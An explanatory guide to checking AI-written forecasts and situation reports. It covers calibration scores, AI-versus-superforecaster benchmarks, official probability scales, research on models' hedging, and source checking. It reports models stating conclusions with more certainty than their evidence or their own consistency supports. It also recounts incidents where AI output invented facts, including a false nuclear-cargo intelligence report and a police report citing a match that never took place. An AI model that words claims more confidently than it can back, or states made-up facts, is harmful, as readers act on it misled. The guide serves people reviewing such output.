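# Reviewing AI-generated forecasts and situation reports for calibration and overconfidence

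## Forecasts, situation reports and the meaning of calibration

A forecast is a stated probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date, such as a 30% chance that a central bank cuts its main interest rate before 1 July. A situation report is a dated, attributed document that sets out what is happening, how many people it affects and what they need. Until recently, only people wrote either. AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now write them too, sometimes with no human author, and recipients have to decide whether to accept the text. Reviewing it for calibration and overconfidence means checking whether the certainty it expresses, in numbers and in words, fits the evidence.

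Most readers of these texts cannot go and look for themselves. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst under the pseudonym Martin describes intelligence work as a delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles in person. Relief planners, who may be a continent away from an emergency, similarly use situation reports from the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs to decide where food and shelter should go.

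Firms mostly want forecasts. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes hedge funds as the quickest buyers. It also mentions Mantic, a start-up that supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation and has worked for the British government. Price is a large part of the appeal of AI forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters, people with top forecasting records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to an Economist article that the Hindustan Times carried in September 2026. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. At that price, an organisation can easily order more forecasts than its staff have time to read closely.

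In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no human took part in the writing, and the report may be the first of its kind. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Defense One's account of Ellis's speech, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), says only that AI generated the report and leaves open whether an analyst then edited it. Ellis plans a more modest role for AI in daily use, with "coworkers" that help write and review reports by drafting key judgements, editing for clarity and comparing drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, while people keep the important decisions.

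### How an AI system produces them

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and for bots (programs that submit forecasts on their own), has published the prompt that its in-house bots use. A news service first gathers recent coverage. The model receives a summary of this coverage, many paragraphs long, along with the question, some background, today's date and the resolution criteria, which are the exact conditions under which the answer counts as yes. Following the prompt, the model writes down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in no and one that ends in yes. It then writes its rationale, the reasoning an AI system gives for its forecast. For this step, the prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. The last line is a probability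 between 0% and 100%.

In this recipe, the model that picks the number works from the summary without access to the articles, so a mistake in the summary passes into the rationale. The model writes its reasons before the number, but no step calculates the number from those reasons, so the two may not match.

Stronger forecasting systems add more stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the pipeline of Cassi AI, whose system led that benchmark in July 2026. Cassi's software generates sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

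Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial run of FutureSearch's system. The blogger Scott Alexander asked it how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, after some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections. Within two minutes the system had launched three subagents (helper processes that each research one piece of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, a forecast that no one can fully score until 2040. It gave four reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable leaves little slack, people may not bother with a daily nasal spray against a mild illness, and the United States has no routine count of colds across the population. The fourth reason bears much more on whether anyone could show that colds had halved than on whether they would. A reader who wants to know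 how likely the project is to succeed might reasonably raise the estimate to remove the effect of that reason.

An AI system produces a situation report in much the same stages as a forecast. It searches, selects, summarises, and fits the result into a standard format. The report has no final number, so readers get only sentences and have no percentage to dispute.

### Calibration and the Brier score

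Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to a large number of events and about 70% of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the record or the evidence warrants, and underconfidence is the reverse. A forecaster who keeps giving 5% to events that happen 20% of the time is overconfident, even though the stated probability is low.

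The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

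Suppose that seven out of ten events happen, and that three forecasters each gave one and the same probability to all ten.

| Probability given to every event | Squared gap for each of the 7 that happened | Squared gap for each of the 3 that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 90% was right to consider the events likely, since most of them happened, but scored no better than the one who said 50% for everything. The three misses scored 0.81 each, which cancelled out the advantage gained on the other events.

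The forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated in this example but not much use, because nobody can tell from the forecasts which seven events will happen. Separating the events that will happen from those that won't is a different skill, called refinement. The Brier score depends on both calibration and refinement, and statisticians can split it into a part for each.

Ten events are also far too few to show overconfidence. Even if 90% were exactly right for each of ten independent events, there would be about a 7% chance that seven or fewer happened. A single event tells a reviewer almost nothing, because any forecast strictly between 0% and 100% allows for either outcome. This is why the definition of overconfidence refers to "the record or the evidence". A reviewer can check a long run of forecasts against the record, but normally has only a single report, which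 can be checked only against its evidence.

### Where AI forecasting stands in late 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing the two. ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates that the institute applies to series such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction platforms, and more of them call for judgement about a one-off event. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

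"Parity" here means that a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41). This is weaker than showing that they are equally accurate. The institute also acknowledged the larger problem that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Later comparisons rely on a statistical extrapolation, which grows less reliable with time.

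Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes that baseline in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts are a snapshot from July 2024 of individuals who worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. Hatch, also writing for Good Judgment, adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer models and the superforecasters never forecast the same questions. Another concern is that models may copy market prices. In earlier results from the institute, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and Good Judgment considers it unexplored whether today's leading systems do something similar.

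These objections about the baseline seem right, and the institute concedes a good part of them. They leave the parity claim unproven, but they fall far short of showing that the humans are ahead. The institute has promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions avoid the problem of the old baseline. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. One developer, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot in under 150 hours. The Hindustan Times article points out that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the contest looks only four months ahead. While the contest was running, Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautioned in Telling the Future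 (2026) that AI successes in such tournaments are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

Metaculus runs a stricter test in its FutureEval series, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, where zero means the teams did equally well. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points. Good Judgment's reply cites Metaculus for the professionals leading "by a large margin", which was a fair description of 2025 but no longer is. Hatch would reply that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters, a title that Good Judgment reserves for people who have passed its certification and who forecast as a team.

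The best AI systems are now about as good as strong human forecasters on precisely worded questions that resolve within months. It is still unclear how these systems compare with superforecasters working in their usual way.

### Why a good average does not clear a single report

Even a system with a record like Cassi's needs its reports checked, because a good average score can hide a serious error. One forecast of 99% for an event that then fails to happen has a squared gap of 0.98, which adds less than 0.01 to the Brier score over a hundred forecasts. A system can therefore be disastrously sure of something false once in a hundred forecasts and still have an excellent average, and the reader can't tell from that average whether a given forecast is the bad one. The spring 2026 round of FutureEval is a milder example of an average hiding differences between individual forecasts. Metaculus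 found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the two teams were nearly level on average because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The impressive averages also come from the best systems. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots in the summer tournament, not just the top ten, the team trailed the professionals by 12.08 points a question. A reader who knows only that "AI" wrote a report can't tell whether it came from a strong system or a weak one.

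AI forecasting accuracy also seems to depend on the kind of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But he cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding from about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. The models have changed since then, and the experts he talked to expected gradual improvement, but they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at these questions. Briefs about strikes and wars are full of conditionals, so a strong record on traditional questions may be weak evidence of their reliability. Alexander also observes that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year.

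Tournaments also score only the probability, so a bot that reaches a good one from a garbled summary gets full marks. Telling the Future notes that AI forecasting agents still sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, though de Neufville is optimistic about them overall. Good Judgment describes a subtler problem, from a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system did no worse than the market, but its rationale for one meeting showed that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A trader who had already looked at the market price and then took this forecast as a second opinion would be counting the same evidence twice. The trader would have to read the rationale to discover this, because the accuracy score doesn't show it.

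A case that came to light in September 2026 involved an intelligence report rather than a forecast. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* summarises the rest of CNN's account, which relies on unnamed sources. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot's answer combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials. Aircraft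 were reportedly in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship before officials looked more closely and found the error.

Forecasting leaderboards don't measure failures like that one, because the error was in a statement about the present. By the time officials saw the statement, it was formatted like an ordinary intelligence report. US officials also told CNN that there is no single set of standards for verifying what these systems generate.

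### The port-strike brief and the five parts of a judgement

The brief below and its source file are invented. The brief illustrates the kind of short text that an AI system might send to a grain trader or a food-aid agency.

> Dockers began a 48-hour warning strike. Three outlets report that talks have collapsed. The union president says the next stage will be total. The union will therefore call an indefinite strike by 31 March, which will halt the country's grain exports. The probability of the strike is 85%.

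The source file, meaning the material that the system had when it wrote the brief, contains the following:

- The three outlets reprint one news agency's story.
- According to that story, the two sides adjourned the talks.
- The union president, after promising that the next stage would be total, added that members will meet to decide.
- Of ten earlier warning strikes, three led to an indefinite strike.
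- The port handles 40% of the country's grain exports.

The first three sentences of the brief are a situation report. The rest is a forecast, given first in words and then as a number. The brief is a useful example because most of it is close to something in the file, so a busy reader who compared the two quickly might well accept it.

An analytical judgement like this one has five parts that can each be wrong independently: fact, inference, direction, degree and wording. *Fact* is whatever the text presents as already true, such as three outlets reporting that talks have collapsed. *Inference* is the step from the facts to a further claim. In the brief, "therefore" marks one such step, from the dispute so far to an indefinite strike, and "which will halt" marks another, from a strike at this port to a halt in the whole country's exports.

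*Direction* is whether the evidence makes a claim more or less likely. A warning strike presumably makes an indefinite strike more likely than it would be in a month of labour peace, so on direction the brief looks reasonable. *Degree* is how much more likely, and the brief's answer is 85%. The file offers a figure to set beside it, the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before: three times in ten. *Wording* is the strength of the language. "The union will call" leaves no room for doubt, while 85% leaves a 15% chance that no such strike comes, so the brief expresses two levels of certainty about one event. (Intelligence services have official scales that tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability.)

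Correcting one part does little to correct the others. An editor who changed "collapsed" to "adjourned" would correct the fact but leave the 85% unchanged. Changing "will" to "may" would soften the sentence without changing the number or supplying the missing step between one port and a national halt. A reviewer who agreed that the warning strike points towards an indefinite one would have confirmed only the direction of the forecast, and the forecaster in the table who leaned the right way at 90% did no better than 50%.

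## Checking the wording for certainty it should not carry

Wording is the easiest of the five parts to check, because a reviewer can do most of the checking with only the report. The check has four steps.

1. Mark every sentence that makes a judgement, meaning a claim about the future, a cause, an intention or anything else that the writer could not simply look up. Leave out judgements that the report attributes to someone else.
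2. Translate the wording of each judgement into a probability range, using a published scale.
3. Compare that range with any number the report gives for the same event, and with the rationale.
4. Flag each mismatch and note both levels of certainty.

When a report's wording and its stated probability express different levels of certainty, the reviewer has to check the evidence to find out which to change. For example, a report might call an event "likely" and also give it a 95% probability.

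The rationale matters in step 3 because it often contains doubts that the finished text leaves out. If a bot using Metaculus's prompt has described a scenario in which the answer is no, but the finished text uses "will" without qualification, then the text has omitted that scenario.

### Two official scales

American intelligence analysts have a scale for step 2 in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick. The table shows the seven bands of each scale side by side, in order.

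| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
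| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales mostly agree, except in the middle. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst but a "realistic possibility" to a British one, which sounds much more alarming. Neighbouring American bands share an endpoint, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them, and exactly 50% has no term. A reviewer should therefore ignore a mismatch of one or two percentage points at the edge of a band.

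ODNI gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly discourages mixing them. A reader who sees "very likely" in one paragraph and "highly probable" in the next may look for a difference in meaning that isn't there. The UK government has its analysts use such terms instead of numbers because, in its view, a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't come from quantitative data. AI forecasts usually include a number, so a reviewer can also look it up on the scale to see which word should appear in the text.

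Neither scale has a term for 0% or 100%, so an unqualified statement that something will happen expresses more certainty than either scale allows.

If nobody told an AI system to follow either scale, it hasn't broken a rule by departing from them, and the translation only shows how a reader who knows the scale would interpret its words. An organisation that commissions such reports can avoid the ambiguity by specifying one scale in the system's instructions and printing it in every report.

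### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence, as ODNI uses the word, is how good the basis for the likelihood estimate is, which depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a roughly even chance to a strike at a port that hardly anyone reports on, but with low confidence, because one good new source could change that estimate substantially, while it wouldn't change the estimate for the coin.

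The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Some readers will take "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that the attack is more than likely, when the analyst meant only that the sources are good. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, traces the rule to complaints from senior readers who found such statements confusing. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, responded in 2013 with guidance that separated the two, and ODNI added the rule to the directive in 2015.

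According to the National Intelligence University paper, the rule did not end the confusion. Its main criticism is that probability and confidence are never fully separate, because the same considerations bear on both. In the paper's invented example, an analyst can plausibly judge that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and have moderate confidence in that judgement. But pairing "almost certainly" with low confidence makes no sense, because nobody with a poor basis for a judgement could be almost certain of it. The criticism is right, but the distinction is still useful to a reviewer, because an extreme probability on a weak basis is easy to spot once a report states the two separately.

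In AI research, "confidence" usually means the probability that an answer is correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They asked 11 models how likely their own answers were to be right. The average estimate was 88%, but the models were right 79% of the time. "High confidence" in an AI-written brief could therefore describe the sources or just mean "very likely". The reviewer should look for the reason that ODNI requires analysts to give. If the next sentence describes the sources, the phrase refers to the basis for the judgment. If no reason follows, the reviewer should ask for one. The nine-point gap also matters for step 3, because wording that matches an overconfident number is overconfident too.

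### Certainty in ordinary words

The scales cover only words that openly express probability, but much of the excess certainty in a report comes from words a reviewer wouldn't think to look up there. The examples below are invented variations on the port strike.

| Wording | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "will" | "The union will call a strike." | Leaves no chance that the event fails to happen |
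| "Confirms" | "The president's speech confirms that a strike is coming." | Turns a piece of evidence into proof |
| "Therefore" | "The talks have adjourned. A strike therefore follows." | Presents a probable step as a logical consequence |
| Forecast in the present tense | "Grain exports stop on 1 April." | Gives a prediction the grammar of a timetable |
| Hedge missing from the summary | Body: "A strike is likely if members approve it." Summary: "Indefinite strike ahead." | Leaves anyone who reads only the summary with a stronger claim |

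A text search will quickly find "will", "confirms" and "therefore", though many of the hits will be harmless. "Members will meet on 12 March" is fine if the meeting is in the union's calendar, and "therefore" is fine in front of a calculation. The reviewer has to read the text to find forecasts written in the present tense. To find missing hedges, the reviewer has to compare each sentence of the summary with the sentence in the body that it condenses. This is tedious, but it is probably the most valuable comparison in the check, since many recipients will read only the summary.

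An editor checking for overconfident uses of "will" can easily make a forecast too vague. "The dockers could escalate, which might affect exports" can't be wrong, because it is true whether or not there is a strike, and "could" is compatible with both a 2% and a 90% chance. The UK government warns its analysts against this pattern ("if X were to occur then Y might happen") because it hints at a judgement without making clear what the judgement is. Under its *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a proper judgement has a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, and some conceivable evidence would count against it. ODNI similarly tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

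A reviewer can combine a forecast of 30% with a hundred others in a Brier score to see how the set performs, which is impossible with "could", even though a single outcome can't refute either kind of forecast. Sherman Kent, an early and influential American analyst, described the remedy in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he wrote that his office's duty was to decide how likely an attack was, and only then to draft language that would convey that judgement exactly.

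### How people and models read probability words

A scale helps only if readers understand its words roughly as it defines them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reviews the research on human readers. Its benchmark is an analysis by Mosteller and Youtz, which pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of them meant. The main exception is "possible", which some people take to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%, so the average of about 37% may match hardly anyone's interpretation.

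People are also less precise about negative words such as "unlikely" than about positive ones. In the pooled data, the average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, not the 100 expected if the words were mirror images. Calling a strike "unlikely" therefore leads readers to put its probability about 15 points lower than calling the absence of a strike "likely" does. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cautions that readings of hedges vary substantially from person to person, and suggests treating each hedge as a spread of values, not a single value.

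Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert eleven expressions ranging from "impossible" to "certain" into whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each model rated each expression ten times. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and their numbers were mostly close to the human averages, but somewhat higher for positive and negative words alike. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people.

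That experiment tests how models interpret the words, but a reviewer cares more about how models use them in writing. In a test closer to this, the same team gave each model a number, had it choose a word for that number, and then asked it in a separate query to turn the word back into a number. Most models, especially the frontier ones, gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

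In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined words that models chose in their own answers. They compiled a table of 115 expressions with the numbers people attach to them, drawing on an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions using these expressions, and checked whether the human values separated right answers from wrong ones. The values did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school-level maths problems. Duan and colleagues also found that models use "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do, which fits the gap between 51 and 37.

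A reviewer who finds "possible" in an AI-written report should ask for a number, because readers disagree about what probability the word conveys and models seem to use it for higher probabilities than the average reader assumes. For other common probability words, the probabilities people usually attach to them are a fair first approximation of how models use them.

Using a language model to translate expressions of likelihood into numbers can introduce bias. Belém and colleagues found in 2024 that models assign a higher number to the same expression when they rate the attached statement as true, and that this effect is much larger in models than in people. A model that already gives a strike a high probability may assign too high a number to "a strike is likely". It would be safer to give the model only "the event is likely", without naming the strike.

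### Whether the wording matches the model's own uncertainty

Even a word that everyone understands may misrepresent how settled the system's answer was. Language models usually produce text with some randomness, so someone with access to the system can ask it the same question many times and see how much the answers agree. If one run predicts a strike and the next predicts a settlement, "will" is too strong in both reports.

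Yona and colleagues turned this idea into a score in 2024, and Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, applied a version of it to 16 models on 10 sets of questions. They split each response into separate assertions. A second language model then rated the decisiveness of each assertion, meaning how certain its wording sounds, from 0 to 1. To measure the first model's own confidence, they drew 20 more answers to the same question. An answer that supported the assertion counted as 1, one that didn't address it as 0.5, and one that conflicted with it as 0. The average of these is the confidence, and the score for a response with $N$ assertions is

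$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\,\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\,\right|$$

where $\text{dec}(A_n)$ is the decisiveness of assertion $n$ and $\text{conf}(A_n)$ is the confidence in it. Suppose a system writes that the union will call an indefinite strike, with a decisiveness of 1. In 20 reruns it predicts the strike 12 times, leaves the matter open 4 times and predicts a settlement 4 times. The confidence is (12 + 2 + 0) / 20 = 0.7, and the score for that assertion is 0.7. Wording at the level of "likely" would have scored much closer to 1.

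When they were not told to express uncertainty, the models often wrote with a decisiveness near 1 even when their repeated answers disagreed badly. Their average scores, which give equal weight to every level of confidence, ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several simple prompts, the scores rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

These scores are worse than they look. Under equal weighting, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and one that words everything at half strength, whether or not it would give the same answer again, scores 0.75. None of the 16 models averaged that high. The measure therefore rewards blanket hedging, which is also what makes "could" useless. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence across the question sets is more informative, and it was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models.

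The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of the same kind between 0.5 and 0.7 for current leading models. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, most of them reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. They found that training a model to reason did not by itself bring its wording closer to its confidence, and that prompts that had helped earlier models mostly failed to help these.

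If a model uses "likely" in its own way but consistently, a reviewer could learn what probability the word stands for. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency on 13 models and 11 question sets. For each hedge, they measured how much a model's repeated answers agreed when it used that hedge, then checked whether that level of agreement held on other questions. For GPT-5, the level learned on one set of questions was off by an average of 0.11 for new questions from the same set. For questions from a different set, it was off by an average of 0.26, which is wider than any band in the American scale.

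Gemini 3.1 Pro looks better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. However, all its hedges sat at nearly the same level of confidence, which probably makes the level easier to predict and certainly makes the choice of hedge less informative. Most models' hedges seemed to rank in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reviewer can learn much more from whether such a model hedges a sentence than from whether the hedge is "likely" or "probably".

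When the stakes justify it, a reviewer should rerun the system and count how often it reaches the same conclusion, instead of relying on the report's wording. At a few dollars a forecast, this is affordable. Rerunning only the writing stage on a fixed source file tests how consistently the model reaches its conclusion from that file. Rerunning the search too shows whether the conclusion also depends on which articles the search returned.

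Low agreement between runs is a good reason to weaken a sentence, but high agreement is a poor reason to strengthen one, because a model can make the same mistake twenty times. Gani and colleagues report results for a small DeepSeek model on HLE, a set of very hard expert questions. The steps in its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.68, and on average 65% of resampled continuations were consistent with the original step. The firmness of the wording therefore roughly matched the model's consistency on average, yet it got only 6% of the questions right. Other ways of estimating a model's confidence, from its internal states or the probabilities it gives to each next word, can also produce quite different numbers for the same text. For another model on the same questions, the three methods gave 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70.

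### The port-strike brief

The first two sentences of the brief report the warning strike and the talks and make no forecast. The third contains "will" ("the next stage will be total"), but the certainty is the union president's. The reviewer can skip all three when checking the wording, though their facts still need to be checked.

The fourth sentence expresses two different levels of confidence in a strike. "The union will therefore call an indefinite strike by 31 March" reads as near certainty, at or beyond the top of both scales. "Therefore" strengthens that impression by presenting the strike as following from the president's remark. But the sentence also gives a probability of 85%, which is "very likely" in American terms and "highly likely" in British ones. If near certainty means 99%, the wording implies a 1% risk for a grain trader who would lose heavily if the port stayed open.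 The stated probability implies a 15% risk, fifteen times as high.

The second judgement, "which will halt the country's grain exports", has no number. If it means that the strike will happen and stop exports, its probability can't exceed the strike's 85%. It may mean only that a strike would stop exports if the union called one, which is a conditional forecast and needs its own probability.

Whether 85% is itself justified depends on the evidence, so at this stage the reviewer can only make the words agree with it:

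> An indefinite strike by 31 March is very likely (85%). Confidence in this estimate is low because it rests on one news agency's story and the record of ten earlier strikes.

The second sentence is worth writing out even if the reviewer later deletes it. It puts a high probability next to a thin basis, which is uncomfortably similar to the Sylvania example and gives the reviewer a reason to check the number closely. The new version omits the halt in exports because the brief gives no probability to match the wording to. The reviewer should send that claim back to the system and ask for a probability.

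## Checking factual claims against their sources

The wording check did not cover the first three sentences of the port-strike brief because they make no forecast. But the 85% forecast depends on them, and a reviewer needs the source file to tell whether they are right.

Reviewers check whether each claim is grounded, meaning that the source given for it, or the material supplied to the system, states or implies it. A grounded claim can still be false if the brief repeats a newspaper's mistake, and a model can produce a correct figure from memory with no source behind it. But a reviewer with the source material can usually tell in a few minutes whether a claim is grounded, while finding out whether talks at a distant port really broke down might take a day of phone calls.

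### Checking claim by claim

1. Split the text into claims that could each be true or false on their own. Write out names in place of pronouns, and keep every date, place and quantity.
2. Find the passage that the text cites for each claim. If it cites nothing, search the source file.
3. Read the passage along with the sentences around it, and copy out the words that bear on the claim.
4. Label the claim. "Supported" means that the passage states or implies it, "contradicted" means that the passage is incompatible with it, and "not found" means that no passage settles it either way.

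Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because sentences are often only partly correct. For example, a report might say, "The union, which has 4,000 members, rejected the employers' offer on Monday." A reviewer who finds the rejection in the source may well accept the whole sentence, even if the source doesn't give the membership figure or the day.

A reviewer should correct a claim that a source contradicts. A claim marked "not found" could still be true and might only need a source, but the reviewer should remove it if nobody can find one.

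To check an attributed statement such as "The union president says the next stage will be total," the reviewer checks whether the president said it. Whether the president is right is a separate claim, which needs its own source if the brief relies on it.

Copying out the source's words that support a claim is tedious, but it stops the reviewer from accepting a passage just because it is on the right subject. The words should come from the original document, because a summary, such as the one Metaculus's bots receive, may itself contain the mistake.

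### Four ways for a citation to fail

The simplest failure is an invented source. Language models are good at imitating real references, so the title and date may look right even when the document doesn't exist. The reviewer has to look for the document on the publisher's site. A dead link doesn't prove the source was invented, because the page may have moved.

A citation to a real source that doesn't contain the claim is harder to catch than one to an invented source. The link works and the headline is on the right subject, so a reviewer can find the error only by reading the passage.

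A figure can also be true but outdated. A death toll of 40 might be correct on Monday morning and far too low by Wednesday. The reviewer should look for the date the figure applies to, which may be earlier than the source's publication date, and then for a newer report in the same series. Adding the date to the sentence often solves the problem, since "40 people had died by Monday morning" stays true.

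The last failure is citing several sources that trace back to one origin. Each may support the claim, so the four steps above won't reveal the problem. The reviewer has to find out who observed the event or gave the information for each one. Credits to the same news agency, identical quotations and shared mistakes are all signs of a common origin. Three reprints of one story should change a probability about as much as a single source would.

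### The match that never took place

Britain's West Midlands Police made several of these errors in a single document. In autumn 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group considered whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The police recommended against it, largely because of disorder around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting supporters no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to put their information in writing for another meeting on 24 October.

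*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the Chief Inspector of Constabulary to the Home Secretary, lists eight inaccurate statements in a police report. The first was that Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. The chief constable told inspectors and Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee from the force told inspectors that the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable later apologised to the committee in a letter that, according to Sky Sports, corrected earlier evidence blaming a Google search.

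The false match appeared in writing eight days after the group had first advised the ban, so an AI error did not cause that advice. The error could still have mattered, because the group's chair intended to use the written report to reconsider the question from scratch.

Most of the other statements concerned Amsterdam. Four of them show how far a text can drift from a real source.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found |
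|---|---|
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave inspectors a figure of 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The force's own records said about 2,000. |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal. |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official Dutch report mentioned one assault on one driver. |
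| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

The claim about the river contradicts its source, since it presents the victim as the attacker. The statements in the last two rows exaggerate real incidents. A reviewer who checked only whether the Dutch reports mentioned taxi drivers and injured officers would have accepted both statements.

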